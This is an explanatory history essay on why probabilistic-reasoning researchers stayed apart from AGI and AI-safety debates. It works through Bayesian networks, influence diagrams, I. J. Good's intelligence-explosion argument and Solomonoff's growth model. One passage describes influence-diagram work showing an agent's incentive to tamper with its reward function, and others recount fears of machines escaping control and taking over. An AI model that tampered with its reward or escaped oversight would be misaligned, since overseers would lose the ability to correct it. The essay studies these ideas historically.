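# Why researchers in probabilistic reasoning stayed mostly apart from debates on AGI and AI safety

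## The two communities and how to tell that they were apart

Probabilistic reasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that uses probability theory to draw conclusions from incomplete or unreliable evidence. Its researchers write programs that work out which disease best explains a patient's test results, or where a robot is when its sensors are noisy. Since 1985, many of them have met each year at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Their work overlaps with statistical machine learning, the study of programs that fit models to data. Researchers in that field judge a program by statistical theory and by its accuracy on data that was not used to fit the model. Here, "the probabilistic reasoning community" means the people who published at UAI and in that overlapping area.

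AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people as a threat to human survival.

The two communities pictured a rational agent in much the same way. It holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best expected result. But from the 1990s to the mid-2010s, few of the people who worked on this mathematics joined the discussion of human-level AI and its dangers.

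### A network with three nodes

The community's signature tool was the Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows record direct dependence. Charniak (1991) explained it in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, a tutorial for AI researchers who knew little probability. In his example, a man comes home at night and wants to know whether his family is out before he tries the doors. The dog usually goes in the back yard when nobody is home, but it also goes there when it has bowel trouble.

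That gives three yes-or-no nodes: family out (F), bowel trouble (B) and dog out (D), with arrows from F and B to D. Charniak put the probability of F at 0.15 and that of B at 0.01, before any evidence. The dog's whereabouts depend on both:

| Family out? | Bowel trouble? | Probability that the dog is out |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 |
| yes | no | 0.90 |
| no | yes | 0.97 |
| no | no | 0.30 |

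There is no arrow between F and B, which amounts to an assumption that the family's outings and the dog's digestion have nothing to do with each other. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of small local pieces:

P(F, B, D) = P(F) × P(B) × P(D | F, B)

Now the man sees the dog in the yard. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the family is out, in the light of that evidence:

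P(F | D) = P(D | F) × P(F) / P(D)

If the family is out, the dog is out with probability 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.901. If the family is home, the probability is 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.30, or about 0.307. Weighting these by 0.15 and 0.85 gives P(D) ≈ 0.396, so P(F | D) ≈ 0.135 / 0.396 ≈ 0.34. Seeing the dog more than doubles the probability that the family is out. If the man then learns that the dog is ill, the probability drops back to about 0.15, because the illness already explains why the dog is out.

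With three nodes, the graph needs six numbers where a complete table would need seven. The difference grows quickly as nodes are added. Charniak's full version has five nodes and needs 10 numbers instead of 31, and a ten-node version needs 21 instead of 1,023. But exact calculation in these networks is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and in 1991 a network of a few dozen nodes could already take too long. The community put a great deal of effort into that problem.

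### From beliefs to actions

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes. In Charniak's story, the most convenient door may be double-locked when nobody is home, so the man must choose between that door and a side door further round the house. The decision node gets an arrow from D, since he sees the dog before he chooses. The value node gets arrows from the decision and from F, since he cares about how easily he gets in.

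Charniak gives no values, so suppose that walking straight in through the convenient door is worth 10, finding it double-locked is worth 0, and going directly to the side door is worth 7 whether or not anyone is home. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the convenient door, it is 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 0 = 6.6. For the side door, it is 7, so the side door is the better choice. If he had not looked in the yard, the convenient door would have been better, with an expected utility of 8.5, and it becomes better again if he learns that the dog is ill.

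Researchers built serious systems this way. PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, covered 60 diseases and more than 130 observable features, and it used expected utility to choose the next test. It could also recommend treatments, but Charniak reports that people did not use it for that because the recommendations seemed to depend on details of the utilities, such as how much pain a patient would accept for a given cut in the risk of death. People in the field therefore already knew, in a modest medical form, the difficulty of writing down what people want, and practitioners dealt with it by keeping the program out of treatment decisions.

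Accounts differ on how central decisions were to the community. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did more than anyone to bring Bayesian networks into AI, wrote in *Influence Diagrams* (2005) that influence diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning research and that Bayesian networks became the focus. Boutilier, in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (2005), called their impact substantial. The two may have had different research in mind. But if Pearl is right, most of the effort went into modelling what an agent believes rather than what it wants.

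Safety researchers later relied heavily on the second half. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) at the AI company DeepMind drew the main proposals for safe AI as influence diagrams so that readers could compare them. One diagram starts from an ordinary learning agent, whose actions change the state of the world and whose reward depends on that state. They then add a node for the reward function, since in practice it runs on a physical machine that the agent's actions might affect. This creates a path from the agent's decision, through the reward function, to the reward, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper with its reward function instead of doing the task.

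### AGI, the intelligence explosion and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine ability once machines can design better machines. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend.

These worries date back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about "the dominance of the machine" (quoted in *Contesting AI Safety*, Tech Policy Press). In the 2000s, the people discussing them were mostly Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the small nonprofit then named the Singularity Institute, and readers of web forums. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) had plenty to summarise when they surveyed this literature in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, whose forum announcement mentions more than 250 references.

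Well-known scientists joined the debate on AI safety late and around the same time. According to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded a centre for existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014 three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a widely noticed article with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. An open letter from many AI experts followed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise dates the formal start of AI safety as a field to the mid-2010s.

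### What "apart" means here

Two groups can be apart in several ways, and the evidence for each is different. They may publish in different places, not cite each other, or go to different meetings. Their members may also say, when asked, that they have never thought about the other group's questions or have a low opinion of them.

An outsider can check where people published, whom they cited, and who spoke at meetings. AUAI, the association that runs the UAI conference, lists proceedings for every year since 1985, and most of the papers are available electronically. Meetings leave programmes and lists of speakers. Nobody seems to have used such records to count the overlap between the two communities for the years before 2015.

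Roytburg and Miller's study of a different gap, between AI safety and AI ethics, shows how such a separation can be measured. AI ethics deals with present harms such as biased systems. They took papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, and linked each pair of co-authors. Homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label, was 83.1%, well above what random shuffling of the labels produced. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups.

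The figure for homophily is high, but about half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both sides. The data are also limited to twelve conferences, which do not include UAI, and start in 2020.

The same method would also work badly on the earlier period. It needs both sides to appear in conference proceedings, and the safety side mostly did not. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as still informal or non-technical. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the big AI meetings. A count of joint papers from 1995 or 2005 would come out near zero for that reason alone. (It would come out near zero for UAI researchers and astronomers as well. The absence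 is interesting only because these two groups shared so much mathematics.)

So for the years that matter most, the case for separation rests largely on testimony from interviews, essays, panel reports and survey answers. Testimony can reveal motives, which paper counts cannot, but it is also easier to misread. For example, the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or they may not have read about AI safety because they were already unconcerned.

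The separation was never complete. Stuart Russell, who wrote the introduction *Bayesian Networks* with Pearl, also put his name to the 2014 article with Hawking. The two communities were still mostly apart, but any explanation of why has to account for the few people who were active in both.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that intellectual commitments kept these researchers out of the debates. People trained to split a large problem into small local ones may find a question about "intelligence" as a whole badly posed. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* quotes a 1998 passage by Michael Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning, on graphical models, the family to which Bayesian networks belong. Jordan wrote that their fundamental idea is modularity, meaning that "a complex system is built by combining simpler parts". If commitments of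 this sort kept researchers away, they should object to concepts and methods, and their objections should be much the same in private as in public.

A more mundane explanation is careers and funding. Young researchers need papers at conferences that hiring committees recognise, and money from funders that recognise their topic. Neither was available for work on AGI risk. This explanation can be tested, because money did arrive in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. If incentives were the obstacle, researchers should have started to move into the area around then.

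Unfortunately, that is also when talk of AI risk became respectable, so the norms of the profession are relevant too. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists police such norms. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) defined boundary work as crediting science with selected characteristics in order to mark some other activity as non-science. He expected scientists to do this when they want to expand into a rival's territory, keep authority and resources to themselves (by branding rivals "pseudo" or "amateur"), or protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

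Two of Gieryn's examples of boundary work fit this subject fairly well. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists shut out the phrenologist George Combe, who read character from the shape of the skull. Combe held that anybody could confirm a scientific claim, and the anatomists replied that only specialists could judge. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, faced with government limits on publication, argued that university research was too basic to contribute much to Soviet military gains. It also reminded legislators how much basic research contributes to technology. An AI researcher might do the same kind of boundary work as the anatomists by calling AGI science fiction, and the same kind as the panel by treating the dangers of AI as the business of whoever deploys it.

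Gieryn added that none of these people acted in "bad faith". Science is both pure and applied, and they picked the description that served them. All three of his cases set science against something outside it. In his conclusion he remarks that specialties within science draw the same boundaries against each other, but he doesn't work out a case. The sign of boundary work would be objections to the speaker's credentials or to the genre, made without addressing the argument.

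The safety community may have contributed to the separation. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that spread its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their study to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that by building their own institutions these researchers left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. An outsider who knew probability theory well might still have found it hard to join them. These sources describe a later and much richer community, though, and earlier evidence is needed to tell whether the same was true in 2005.

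Finally, researchers may have judged soundly on the evidence they had. In 1991, Charniak's program was designed to work out from the sentences "Sue ordered a milkshake. She picked up the straw" whether the straw was for drinking or for animals to sleep on. Someone working on such problems would understandably not worry about superhuman machines. Later developments in AI don't show that this judgment was unsound, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out to be wrong.

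Still, a low probability does not settle the matter under the community's own rule of multiplying probability by the stakes. The answer also depends on whether work done in 1995 or 2005 had any real chance of changing the outcome. Researchers who judged soundly should have had reasons for their view on this, and should have revised it as the systems improved.

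## I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff, probabilists who wrote about superhuman machines

Irving John Good and Ray Solomonoff helped lay the foundations of probabilistic AI and also wrote some of the earliest technical work on machines more capable than people. Good, a British statistician, published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Solomonoff, an American with a physics degree, published a mathematical model of one in 1985, the same year he gave a paper at the first UAI workshop.

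The worry about superhuman machines predates Good and Solomonoff. Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to the writer Samuel Butler in 1863, and thinks such ideas grew gradually as people passed them on. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that even if people could switch the machines off, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Good added an argument for why machine ability might grow very fast, and Solomonoff tried to calculate how fast.

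### Good on evidence and causes

In 1941 Good was Turing's main statistical assistant at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Decades later, when the secrecy had lifted, Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, described how Turing had measured the strength of a clue. The weight of evidence that E gives to a hypothesis H is

W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

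Observing E multiplies the odds on H by the ratio inside the brackets. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a codebreaker could add up the weights of independent clues until the total was large enough to decide between two hypotheses. Turing measured weight in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. In Charniak's example, the ratio for the dog in the yard is 0.901 / 0.307, or about 2.9, so seeing the dog adds about 4.7 decibans in favour of the family being out. Good thought that one deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can feel.

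In 1961 Good used the same quantity to define causation. Suppose that an event F might cause a later event E. He measured the tendency of F to cause E by the weight of evidence against F that would come from E *not* happening, given the state of the world just before F:

Q(E : F) = log [ P(not E | not F) / P(not E | F) ]

If the dog is healthy, it stays in with probability 0.70 when the family is home and 0.10 when the family is out. The ratio is 7, so the family's leaving has a tendency of about 8.5 decibans to cause the dog to be out.

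Good then assigned strengths to whole chains and nets of causes. He required the chains to have what Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, calls the Markov property, meaning that once the middle event is known, the earlier event gives no more information about the later one. Bayesian networks depend on the same kind of independence.

Salmon, a philosopher of science, thought that Good's theory and its two main rivals were seriously flawed. One of his objections uses a game in which a player throws a four-sided die, then draws a card and wins if it is red. If the die lands on 4, the player draws from a deck with only 4 red cards in 16, and otherwise from a deck with a higher share of red cards. Before the throw, the chance of winning is 10/16. If the player throws a 4 and still draws a red card, the 4 was part of the causal chain that led to the win, even though it lowered the chance of winning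 to 1/4. This is a difficulty for any theory in which causes raise the probability of their effects, though Salmon acknowledges that Good suggested a way to handle such cases. Still, Good was calculating with nets of probabilistic causes more than twenty years before the first UAI workshop.

### The ultraintelligent machine

Good worked on his paper about superhuman machines in the same period, starting with talks in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would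 therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step of this argument is fairly secure. If the first machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, it can probably design a better one. But an explosion needs more than one improvement, and each has to make the next reasonably quick. Good gave no argument that they would, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

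The condition about docility contains the whole problem of control, and Good didn't say how to meet it. It is also somewhat circular, because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could rely on the answer only if they already had some control over it, or at least good reason to think it honest. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat remarks that people who quote the passage usually leave this condition out (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*).

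Good also estimated that the machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at £100 billion or more. He doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million to build it. On these figures, the spending pays for itself if it brings more than a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

But Good wrote on the same page that the *sign* of the machine's value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant, and he left this out of his calculation. If the bad outcome would be as bad as the good one is good, the machine's expected value depends on the difference between their probabilities, and if the bad outcome is more likely, the machine isn't worth building even if it costs nothing.

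Good used probability theory throughout the paper. He defined reasoning as logic plus probability. His rational perceiver uses Bayes' theorem and expected utility, and also accounts for the effort of thinking. He even proposed measuring the meaning of a statement as a weight of evidence, based on how the statement changes what a listener is likely to think next.

He also thought that a machine would need to estimate the probabilities of events that have never occurred, because intelligence is partly the ability to cope with new circumstances. The machine was largely an application of his statistics, and he and Turing already had a method for making such estimates. If 20 of the species in a sample of 100 animals turned up exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is about 20/100.

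Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His prediction about the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement and very good at using ordinary language, which is a recognisable description of the large language models of the 2020s.

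Good grew more pessimistic with age. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biographical note, from which Barrat quotes. Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled that his 1965 paper began with the claim that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

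Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's long-time assistant, who remembered that Good had changed his mind. The evidence is thin, a single document quoted by one writer, but the wording is specific. Good still believed in the intelligence explosion, and he had come to a view about whether it would be good or bad for humanity.

### Algorithmic probability

Solomonoff started from a problem that every Bayesian has. People can use Bayes' rule to revise a probability, but they need one to begin with. His answer, which he first published in 1960, assigns a starting probability to any string of data.

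Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1985, online 2013), his paper for the UAI workshop, explains the idea with a coin. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin tosses, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. A fair coin produces any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so

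P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(s)

where the sum runs over all the programs s that produce x. (To avoid counting the same tosses twice, he leaves out any program that merely adds bits to the end of another one on the list.)

Short programs dominate this sum, since a program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. A string of a million 1s has a very short program and therefore a high probability. A string with no pattern has no program much shorter than itself, and its probability is tiny. To predict the next bit, one compares the two possible continuations:

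P(next bit is 1) = P(x1) / [ P(x0) + P(x1) ]

Solomonoff applied this to a puzzle like those in intelligence tests. In each of three pairs of figures, the right-hand figure is the left-hand one upside down, and the question is which of two further pairs belongs with them. The first candidate follows the same rule, so a program can describe all four pairs with a single operation. The second needs an extra operation. If the shortest programs describing the three pairs plus the first candidate are 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits long, and those for the three pairs plus the second are 105, 107 and 108 bits long, adding up the weights makes the first candidate 29.8 times as probable as the second.

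If a program of b bits can describe the probabilities of the process that generates the data, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's predictions are guaranteed to add up to less than about 0.35b, however long the sequence. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total stays below 347 even after a billion predictions.

But no computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, because nobody can be sure of having found all the short programs that produce a string. Someone who has looked for a pattern for a year without finding one might find it in another ten minutes.

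So Solomonoff turned to approximations, and to searching under a time limit. Suppose one candidate solution to a problem has a probability of 0.5 of being right and takes 100 seconds to test, while another has a probability of 0.1 and takes one second. Testing the less likely one first is better, because its probability per second of testing is higher. He adapted a search procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that tests candidates in roughly this order. If the right answer has probability p and takes time t to test, the procedure finds it in less than 2t/p.

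Solomonoff warned against reading this as a solution to most of AI, since somebody still has to put the relevant knowledge into the probabilities. Very little of the system existed as a program, but one feature of the design bears on his other paper of that year. After each problem, the machine would look for a shorter description of everything it knew, including the new solution, and so become better at the next problem. A human operator could do this compression at first, but eventually the machine would do it alone, in effect improving a part of itself.

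All this was within the workshop's subject. Solomonoff told its participants that a large fraction of AI researchers had avoided probabilistic methods and were simply throwing information away, which was the sort of complaint that had led to the workshop. (The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later built AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, on algorithmic probability.)

### The infinity point

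Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years, he expected machines that could improve themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. Human-level ability in several fields would take a few more years. About ten years after that, ten thousand copies of such a machine would match the whole community of computer scientists.

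His model of what happens next has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Spending on machines adds to the community:

dc/dt = R x

R is the rate of spending. If R = 1, a year of spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. And the community makes computing cheaper:

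d(ln x)/dt = A c

In 1985 the price of computing was halving about every four years. To match that rate with c = 1, Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173. If the community doubles to c = 2, the price halves every two years.

The second equation says that dx/dt = A c x. Since R x is dc/dt, this is the same as dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt), and integrating from the start gives

x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

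dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Ordinary exponential growth is proportional to c and takes forever to reach infinity. Here growth is eventually proportional to c², and that is fast enough to get there in a finite time:

T = ∫₁^∞ dc / [ R + (A/2)(c² − 1) ]

If k = 2R/A − 1 is positive, then T = 2 arctan(√k) / (A√k). When k is negative, as it is for R = 0.01, a logarithm replaces the arctangent.

| Spending rate R | T in Solomonoff's essay (years) | T by direct integration (years) |
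|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His figures are all slightly too high, perhaps because he calculated them numerically in steps, but the error doesn't affect his conclusions. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinity point by only 17 years.

To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million after forty years of halving prices. Spending $10 million a year from then on means R = 0.1. This puts the start of the process in 2025 and the infinity point around 2036.

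The start date has only just passed, so it is too early to judge the end of the forecast, but the milestones have not come in the order he gave. In the early 2020s, training very large neural networks produced machines that can read almost any English text, without the general theory of problem solving that he expected to come first.

### If computing stops getting cheaper

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations have broken down, and he suspected that the problem here was the assumption of ever-cheaper computing. Costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies for costs to keep falling through several more powers of ten. He wrote that expecting the trend to continue beyond that was only faith based on past performance.

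His more modest claim was that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. One can test how far this depends on the assumption by putting a limit on x. Once x reaches the limit, c grows in a straight line and never becomes infinite. With R = 0.1, the results are:

| Further fall in the cost of computing after the start | Years until c = 100 |
|---|---|
| 10-fold, then none | 104 |
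| 100-fold, then none | 19 |
| 1,000-fold, then none | 11.3 |
| no limit | 10.9 |

So the infinity isn't necessary. The hundredfold community arrives almost on schedule if costs can fall another thousandfold (on top of the thousandfold fall up to 2025), but it takes a century if they can fall only tenfold.

The speed of the fall is harder to accept than its size. In the version without a limit, c goes from 10 to 100 in roughly the eleventh year, and the cost of computing falls by a factor of 100 in that year. At the 1985 rate, the same fall would have taken over 26 years. New kinds of chip need experiments and factories, and the equations allow no time for either.

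Solomonoff also gave no evidence for the second equation, in which progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of computer scientists grew many times over between the 1950s and 1985. If the equation were right, the halving time should have been shrinking all along, yet he treated four years as the normal rate. Without this feedback, and with costs halving every four years, c would take about 30 years to reach 100, which is still fast but leaves far more time to react.

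In his afterthoughts, Solomonoff conceded that his guess for the cost of brain-like hardware might be 3 to 10 times too low. At the rate of progress he assumed, an error of that size would delay his timeline by about 6 to 13 years. He thought another error might cancel this one. The parts of one large machine would communicate far better than separate scientists do, he reasoned, so matching the whole scientific community would take less hardware than he had estimated.

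Solomonoff was much less worried than Good about controlling superhuman machines. He worried more that a century's worth of inventions might arrive in one year, since people had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could explain to them. He came closest to discussing alignment when he wrote about predictions that come true because someone publishes them. He thought a machine choosing between several such predictions would need "ethical guidelines", or a human to choose for it.

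### Whether the two men were outliers

A commitment to probability cannot by itself explain the separation, because Good and Solomonoff shared that commitment and still wrote about superhuman machines. If anything, it led them towards the subject. Someone who thinks that reasoning is logic plus probability, or that one formula covers all of induction, has little reason to suppose that human intelligence is a natural limit. Both men wanted a general theory, whereas most later work on Bayesian networks dealt with particular problems. That habit may have kept researchers away more than probability itself did.

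Solomonoff had another explanation for the neglect of general theory. In 1985 he complained that too few people were working on it, and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, had lured many bright graduate students into industrial applications. He was not a neutral observer, and he gave no numbers. But his remark is early testimony that careers and money drew researchers away from general theory, whether or not talk of superhuman machines was respectable.

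Good and Solomonoff may have been too unusual to tell us much about their profession. Solomonoff worked mostly outside universities and had no hiring committee to please. His 1960 report came from a firm called Zator Company, and in 1985 his affiliation was Oxbridge Research, with a post office box for an address. Good spent much of his career on secret government work, and by 1965 he had been publishing on probability for fifteen years.

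The objection is correct but limited. Two cases show that a probabilist could take up the subject, but not how a typical one would have fared. And if career concerns kept other probabilists away, we would expect those who wrote about superhuman machines to be the ones with the least to lose.

Good, however, is harder to dismiss as an outsider. Virginia Polytechnic Institute made him a University Distinguished Professor two years after his paper on ultraintelligence, so the paper evidently did him no great harm. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Banks (1996) credits him with around 800 papers and calls him a pioneer of Bayesian statistics. Banks's long opening list of Good's achievements ranges from contingency tables to the fast Fourier transform and even includes an anthology of half-formed scientific ideas that Good edited, but it omits the ultraintelligent machine.

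## The Uncertainty in AI conference and its norms, 1985 to the mid-2000s

The 1985 workshop at which Ray Solomonoff presented algorithmic probability began as a protest against a panel on how programs should represent uncertainty. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States, had held the panel in Austin, Texas, in 1984. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff's (2026) biography of her husband, quotes the workshop organisers' programme note. According to the note, some speakers had implied that a single number could not represent uncertainty, others wanted no numbers at all, and everyone except Judea Pearl thought probability either misguided or inadequate. The organisers wrote that several of them had been using probability in AI and knew this to be false, and that "our outrage at this denigrating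 of probability was the spur".

The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) reproduces Ray Solomonoff's more dramatic version, in which AAAI voted that probability was in no way relevant to AI. The programme note mentions no vote and is probably the better source, since the organisers wrote it within about a year of the panel.

The founders opened the workshop to critics of probability as well as supporters. Peter Cheeseman, one of the founders, held that the many rival schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed" (Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*). But ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers, including one by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, that argues the opposite. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how probability could represent the statement that Mary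 is very likely young, in which both "likely" and "young" are vague.

Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, remembers heated debates in the early years and a truce by the end of the 1980s. Parsons, who was not a probabilist, thought the two sides had agreed to respect each other, but he gathered from conversations he overheard between sessions that the probabilists thought they had won.

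### Certainty factors

Their main opponents represented knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, attached to each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A positive factor meant that the "if" part raised belief in the "then" part, and a negative factor meant that it lowered that belief. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that the developers originally intended certainty factors as an approximation to probability, which they thought unattainable in practice.

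David Heckerman, a Stanford researcher, later worked out what the factors amounted to. Let λ be the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), whose logarithm Good called the weight of evidence. Then a certainty factor is

CF = (λ − 1) / λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if it is less

A certainty factor of 0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio (λ) of about 3.3, or 5.2 decibans. If another rule with a factor of 0.5 (λ = 2) supports the same conclusion, the ratios multiply to about 6.7, and the combined factor is 0.85. MYCIN's own formula for combining rules gives the same answer. People who had adopted certainty factors to avoid probability were still using it, with assumptions they couldn't see.

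One of those assumptions was that a rule holds regardless of how its "if" part came to be believed. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, give a medical counterexample. Take the rule that peritonitis suggests appendicitis, with a factor of 0.7. A patient's vaginal bleeding makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy more likely, and therefore peritonitis too. The rule then raises the probability of appendicitis, when it should fall, because the pregnancy would already explain the peritonitis. (Charniak's dog with bowel trouble is the same case.)

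Certainty factors also left out how common a disease is. Mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, but they can look alike in a biopsy. Suppose mononucleosis is a hundred times as common and the biopsy favours Hodgkin's by a factor of ten. Someone who looks only at the change in belief will pick Hodgkin's, even though mononucleosis is still ten times as likely by Bayes' rule.

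### The charge that probability needed too many numbers

The critics of probability had a serious argument. Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, recalls in *Fond Memories From an Old Student* that builders of early expert systems dismissed probabilities because they presumed they would need exponentially many.

Ten diseases and ten findings, each either present or absent, have 2²⁰ possible combinations. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a complete table needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. An expert who supplied one per second for eight hours a day would take about 36 days, and most of the numbers would be for combinations that nobody has ever seen.

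The earliest medical programs avoided this by assuming that the patient has exactly one of the diseases and that the findings are independent given the disease. That takes 9 numbers for the diseases and 10 × 10 for the findings, 109 in all. Some of these programs did well, but the assumptions are often false, and the method became known as "Idiot's Bayes".

In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no node with k parents needs 2^k numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values. If the ten diseases occur independently and each finding has three of them as possible causes, each disease needs one number and each finding needs eight.

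| Model of ten diseases and ten findings | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Complete table | 1,048,575 |
| One disease at a time, findings independent given the disease | 109 |
| Network with three possible causes for each finding | 90 |
| The same network, plus an arrow from one finding to another | 98 |

The network needs fewer numbers than Idiot's Bayes and lets a patient have several diseases at once. The expert also pays for a dependence only where there is one. The saving isn't guaranteed, however. If every variable depended directly on all the earlier ones, the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹, which is 1,048,575 again. So the reply to the critics rests on a claim about the world, or at least about experts, that most things do not directly depend on most other things. (It also leaves the problem of calculation, which can be slow even when the numbers are few.)

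Pearl expected the reply to work because people reason quickly with uncertain information. He thought that the computational difficulties therefore could not be fundamental and that the right simplifying assumptions would remove them. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, traces the idea of Bayesian networks to this thought and to a paper on how people understand text, which Pearl read in the late 1970s. Pearl therefore started with a question about human thinking in general, and the habit of working on one small domain at a time did not come from that question.

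### Pathfinder

Much of that habit came from medicine. Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases, began in 1983 as a joint project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California. Heckerman built it with Eric Horvitz, Bharat Nathwani and others, and Nathwani, a pathologist, supplied the expert knowledge.

Their first version used logical rules rather than probability, and Nathwani found that it asked too many irrelevant questions. They considered fuzzy logic but dropped it because specialists disagreed about what the descriptions meant. One called a certain type of cell "rare" if there were one to five in a given area, and another if there were one to ten. The next version used the Dempster–Shafer theory, another alternative to probability, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. Then his colleagues switched the program to Idiot's Bayes without telling him. After a few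 cases, he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved significantly. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988, online 2013), Heckerman formally compared Idiot's Bayes, Dempster–Shafer and certainty factors, and Idiot's Bayes agreed best with the expert.

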